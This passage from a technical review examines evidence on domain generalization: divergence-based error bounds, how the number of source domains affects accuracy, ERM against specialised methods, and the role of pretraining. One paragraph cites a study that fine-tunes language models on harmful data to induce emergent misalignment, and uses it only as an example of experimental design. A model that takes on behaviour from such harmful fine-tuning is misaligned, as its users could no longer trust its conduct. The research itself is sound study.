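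Sicilia and colleagues' measurements of λ apply only to networks trained with ERM. Domain-adversarial training can raise λ, but they say it is unclear by how much in practice, and they assume that λ stays small.

### Ranking networks

Vedantam and colleagues also tested whether the bounds rank networks correctly. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated, and averaged it over combinations of training and test domains.

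| Quantity used to predict target error | With λ | Without λ |
|---|---|---|
| Bound with H-divergence | 0.215 | 0.027 |
| Single-source bound with HΔH-divergence | 0.509 | 0.152 |
| Multi-source bound with HΔH-divergence | 0.496 | 0.136 |

Most of the predictive power came from λ, which requires target labels. Source error alone had a correlation of 0.712, so a learner choosing among these networks would have done much better by ignoring the divergence.

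The divergence carries some information about target error. When Vedantam and colleagues fitted weights for source error and single-source HΔH-divergence, the correlation with target error was 0.336 using one set of weights for all environments and 0.772 using separate weights for each. Fitting separate weights requires the target errors of many networks, which a learner facing a new domain does not have.

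A tighter bound did not always rank networks better. On RotatedMNIST, the multi-source bound was very close to the true error, but its rank correlation was 0.422, compared with 0.567 on VLCS.

The best single predictor was the entropy of a network's predictions on unlabelled target images, which is high when the predicted probabilities are spread across classes. It had a correlation of 0.734 but was not derived from a bound. Its small advantage over source error came from RotatedMNIST. On VLCS and PACS, source error was the better predictor.

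### Ranking domains

The bound did better when Chuang and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied the source and target. They used 12 source-target pairs of digit datasets and six pairs of object datasets, and trained on the source without adaptation. Their version of the 2010 bound left out λ and compared only hypotheses with low source error.

They compared it with two other estimates. The first is the network's source error plus the drop in its average confidence from source to target. The second, their own method, trains domain-adversarial networks as "check models" and measures how much these can disagree with the network on the target. The table gives each estimate's average distance from the true target error and its Pearson correlation with that error.

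| Estimate | Digits: distance | Digits: correlation | Objects: distance | Objects: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 bound without λ | 45.0 points | 0.585 | 28.1 points | 0.945 |
| Drop in confidence | 40.6 points | 0.103 | 10.6 points | 0.551 |
| Check models | 7.3 points | 0.880 | 3.4 points | 0.995 |

On objects, the drop in confidence was much closer to the true error than the bound was, but it tracked differences between domain pairs less well. The bound's correlation of 0.945 is based on only six pairs, drawn from three collections. Two of these collections are photographs of office objects taken with different cameras, so a couple of easy pairs may account for much of the correlation.

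The estimate from the check models was more accurate because it uses a much smaller set of alternatives than the HΔH-divergence does. It also depends on the assumption that the check models have low target error, since it can be wrong by as much as the target error of the worst one. If domain-adversarial training aligned the classes wrongly, as in the sliding example, the estimate could be badly wrong.

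### From one source domain to six

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the curvature bound for random domains, also tested the effect of adding domains. They used PACS, Office-Home and Digits-DG, which combines four datasets of digit images. For each target, they fine-tuned a pretrained network on one, two or three source domains, with three random seeds. A fourth setting had six source domains, three of them synthetic. They created the synthetic domains with MixStyle, which mixes the feature statistics of pairs of real sources.

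In most cases, more sources meant a smaller gap between target error and average training error. The two exceptions were PACS with Photo as the target, where the results fluctuated without a clear trend, and Office-Home with Clipart as the target, where the number of sources had less effect.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Photo may be so similar to the sources that extra domains matter little, and that Clipart may be too different for the sources to cover. Both explanations are plausible, but together they could account for a weak effect on almost any target. Pretraining may also explain the Photo result. Networks of this kind are usually pretrained on photographs, so the sources may have added little.

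The synthetic domains contain no information beyond the three real sources. They are not new draws from a meta-distribution, so $k$ is still 3 in the bounds for random domains. If they helped, that would be evidence for this kind of data augmentation, not for the predicted effect of $k$. The real domains only cover $k = 1$ to $k = 3$, where the bounds are usually vacuous. Wang and colleagues do not report holding the total number of images fixed, so adding sources may also have added data.

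The theorem bounds the gap between training and target error, which can shrink without any improvement on the target. If adding a source raises training error from 0% to 5% and leaves target error at 30%, the gap falls from 30 to 25 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues' test of curvature has the same problem. They placed the features on spheres of different sizes, and smaller spheres, which are more curved, generally had smaller gaps, but training accuracy also changed with the radius. They describe the result as supporting evidence rather than a decisive test.

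### Holding the total amount of data fixed

*Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization* (2022) comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of domains. It kept the total number of training images roughly constant by using 60% of the images from each source when there were three sources and a larger share when there were two (about 90% if the sources are equally large). Without any adaptation at test time, average accuracy over VLCS, PACS, Office-Home and the camera-trap benchmark TerraIncognita was 66.5% with three sources and 57.4% with two.

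More data cannot explain this nine-point difference. The theory for random domains predicts a change in this direction, because the domain-level part of the gap depends on $k$ even when $kn$ is fixed. The size of the difference also looks consistent with the theory. If training error is near zero and the gap is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, error should fall from 42.6% with two sources to 34.8% with three, and the observed error with three was 33.5%.

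That agreement is weak evidence for the rate, since many other curves pass near two points. The whole difference could also come from one especially useful source. The two-source figure averages over the three possible pairs of sources, one of which leaves out the source most useful for the target. If leaving out that source lowers the score by 27 points and leaving out either of the others has no effect, the average falls by nine points. The gain would then come from having that particular source rather than from having more sources.

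*Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023) found that the choice of training domains affects accuracy even when their number is fixed. It also tested adding training domains one at a time from DomainNet, a large benchmark with six visual styles, starting with one of two pairs, either paintings and quick drawings or clip art and infographics. Some methods became less accurate as domains were added, even though the training set grew.

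A simulation can draw its domains at random, as the theory requires. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) fixed the total number of examples at either 100,000 or 5,000, varied the number of domains they came from, and plotted the error on new domains against its own theoretical bounds. Ordinary training needed many domains to reach a low error. The error was substantially lower when training randomized only the features that vary between domains but have no real connection to the label. Removing all domain-dependent information, including the useful part, gave a high error that did not fall with more domains.

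The number of domains clearly matters here separately from the amount of data, though the setting was built to satisfy the assumptions. The result for targeted augmentation also agrees with the theory of Gouk and colleagues, in which knowing how domains differ can substitute for having many of them.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses a stricter design for language models. It spreads a fixed amount of harmful fine-tuning data over different numbers of domains, keeping the number of training steps and the tokens per step the same. The four-domain mixture had 230,015 tokens over 142 steps. Each domain also contributes the same examples to a mixture as to a single-domain run with the same per-domain budget, so chance differences between samples cannot affect the comparison. The experiment measures changes in a model's behaviour instead of classification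 error, but image benchmarks could use the same design.

Zheng predicts that the number of examples needed per domain, $n$, should fall in proportion to $1/k$ as the number of domains, $k$, grows, down to a minimum that no number of domains can remove. The theorem behind this prediction does not support it. The theorem bounds how much worse the pooled ERM classifier does on the training data than the best rule for each domain, and it allows those rules to differ. If two domains have the same inputs and opposite labels, each has a perfect rule, and any single classifier's errors on the two domains average 50%, but the theorem's bound still goes to zero as $n$ grows. If all domains share a best rule in $H$, ERM does at least as well as that rule on the training data by definition, so the theorem requires no minimum number of examples.

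### Forty speakers or a thousand

Few experiments vary the number of real domains over a wide range. Eastwood and colleagues used hundreds or thousands of domains in their camera-trap and molecule experiments, but they compared methods without varying that number.

*Generalizing Across Domains via Cross-Gradient Training* (2018) varied the number of training domains, using recordings of spoken commands in which each speaker is a domain. The training sets ranged from 40 speakers to more than 1,000, while the test and validation data stayed the same. The paper's method, which alters training inputs to imitate unseen speakers, helped most with 40 speakers. With more than 1,000, ordinary training reached 88.3% accuracy and the method did not improve on that.

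This fits the view that a large random sample of domains makes special training less necessary. But it does not isolate the effect of $k$, because the full set of speakers also has more recordings.

### ERM against specialised methods

In 2020, the evidence seemed to favour ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) argued that earlier comparisons were unreliable because papers used different datasets, networks and rules for choosing the final model. They built a common test suite, DomainBed, and found that carefully tuned ERM matched or beat most specialised methods. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization In Clinical Settings* reached a similar conclusion for eight methods on medical images and clinical time series. *ERM++* (2023) showed that ERM's performance depended on choices earlier studies had neglected, such as training time and the network's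 starting weights.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (Sener and Koltun, 2023) suggests why a method that shrinks the gap in accuracy between training and new domains might still be less accurate than ERM on new domains. The paper compares results for ERM and CORAL, which makes feature covariances similar across training domains, on WILDS, a benchmark of real shifts such as changes of hospital or camera. CORAL had the smaller gap on seven of nine problems, but ERM was more accurate on new domains on seven of nine, because CORAL's lower accuracy on the training domains outweighed its smaller gap. Results improved significantly when Sener and Koltun reduced the alignment penalty only in ways that did not interfere with minimizing training error.

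### Does model complexity explain the differences?

Li and colleagues proposed another explanation based on their theory, which implies that classifiers for new domains should be simpler. They argued that DomainBed's 20 settings per method and three random seeds were too few to find the right complexity for each method.

A test of the advice used linear classifiers trained on fixed features, with complexity controlled only by regularization strength. On all six benchmarks, the best regularization for a new domain was stronger than the best for familiar domains, as the theory predicts. The best strength for the worst held-out domain was similar to the best for the average.

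They also compared two ways to choose the setting without target data. One tests on held-out examples from the training domains, and the other tests on a whole training domain left out of training. The table shows accuracy on new domains when the models use features from a large pretrained network.

| Benchmark | Held-out examples | Held-out domain |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 70.6% | 74.3% |
| VLCS | 80.5% | 80.4% |
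| Office-Home | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| SVIRO (car interiors) | 95.3% | 97.2% |
| TerraIncognita | 38.8% | 45.4% |

In all 11 comparisons, including those with a smaller network or raw pixels, holding out a domain led to stronger regularization. It raised accuracy in eight comparisons and lowered it by at most 0.2 points in the other three.

Li and colleagues then trained small neural networks with ERM and seven specialised methods, and measured each network's complexity afterwards. ERM networks saved at different points in training had a similar range of accuracy to networks of similar complexity trained with the specialised methods. This suggests that some of those methods may help or hurt accuracy mainly by changing complexity, although the evidence is only correlational.

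These experiments support the bound's qualitative implication but not its numerical value, because the benchmarks have only a few training domains. Regularization may also help for a reason the bound does not describe, such as by stopping a classifier from relying on weak cues that occur in only one training domain.

### How much comes from pretraining?

More recent methods beat ERM by a wide margin, but they start from networks pretrained on a large part of the web. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) compares methods on five DomainBed datasets, starting from a CLIP network pretrained on 400 million images with captions. CLIP maps images and text into the same space, so it can classify an image by finding the closest class name, without any training on the benchmark.

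They split the test images by this closeness, counting an image as well aligned if the network placed it close enough to its correct class name before any fine-tuning. They discarded the lowest-scoring images, many of which had wrong labels, and the highest-scoring ones, which often contained the class name as text. The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains.

| Method | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
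|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 77.7% | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the target as well | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

On four of the five datasets (all but TerraIncognita), fine-tuning with ERM on several labelled domains made the network less accurate on a new domain. No bound based only on the fine-tuning data would predict this, because the network had already learned useful information in pretraining.

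The best methods, CLIPood and MIRO, help keep the network close to its pretrained state. CORAL, which aligns the training domains, did slightly worse than ERM. The results therefore show that specialised methods can beat ERM, but not that reducing the divergence between sources is the way to do it. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to ERM, because Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings instead of retuning every method.

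Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly rely on what the network learned in pretraining. The split probably overstates this reliance, because poorly aligned images are also harder in general. Even the network fine-tuned on the target did 15 points worse on them, and CLIPood did nearly 28 points worse, so difficulty could account for about half of CLIPood's drop.

Overlap with the pretraining data was also a weaker predictor than alignment, which is how well the network had learned to connect similar images with the right label. Having a very similar image in the pretraining set did not reliably lead to a correct answer after fine-tuning.

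Pretraining can change how much a new source helps. If the pretrained network already recognizes sketches, adding sketches to the fine-tuning data may have little effect, but it could help a network pretrained only on photographs a great deal. Pretraining does not by itself explain why accuracy rises as sources are added, because the network starts from the same weights each time. To separate the three explanations, an experiment would have to hold the total amount of data fixed, vary both the number of source domains and which ones are used, and repeat the comparison with networks whose pretraining data exclude the target's style.
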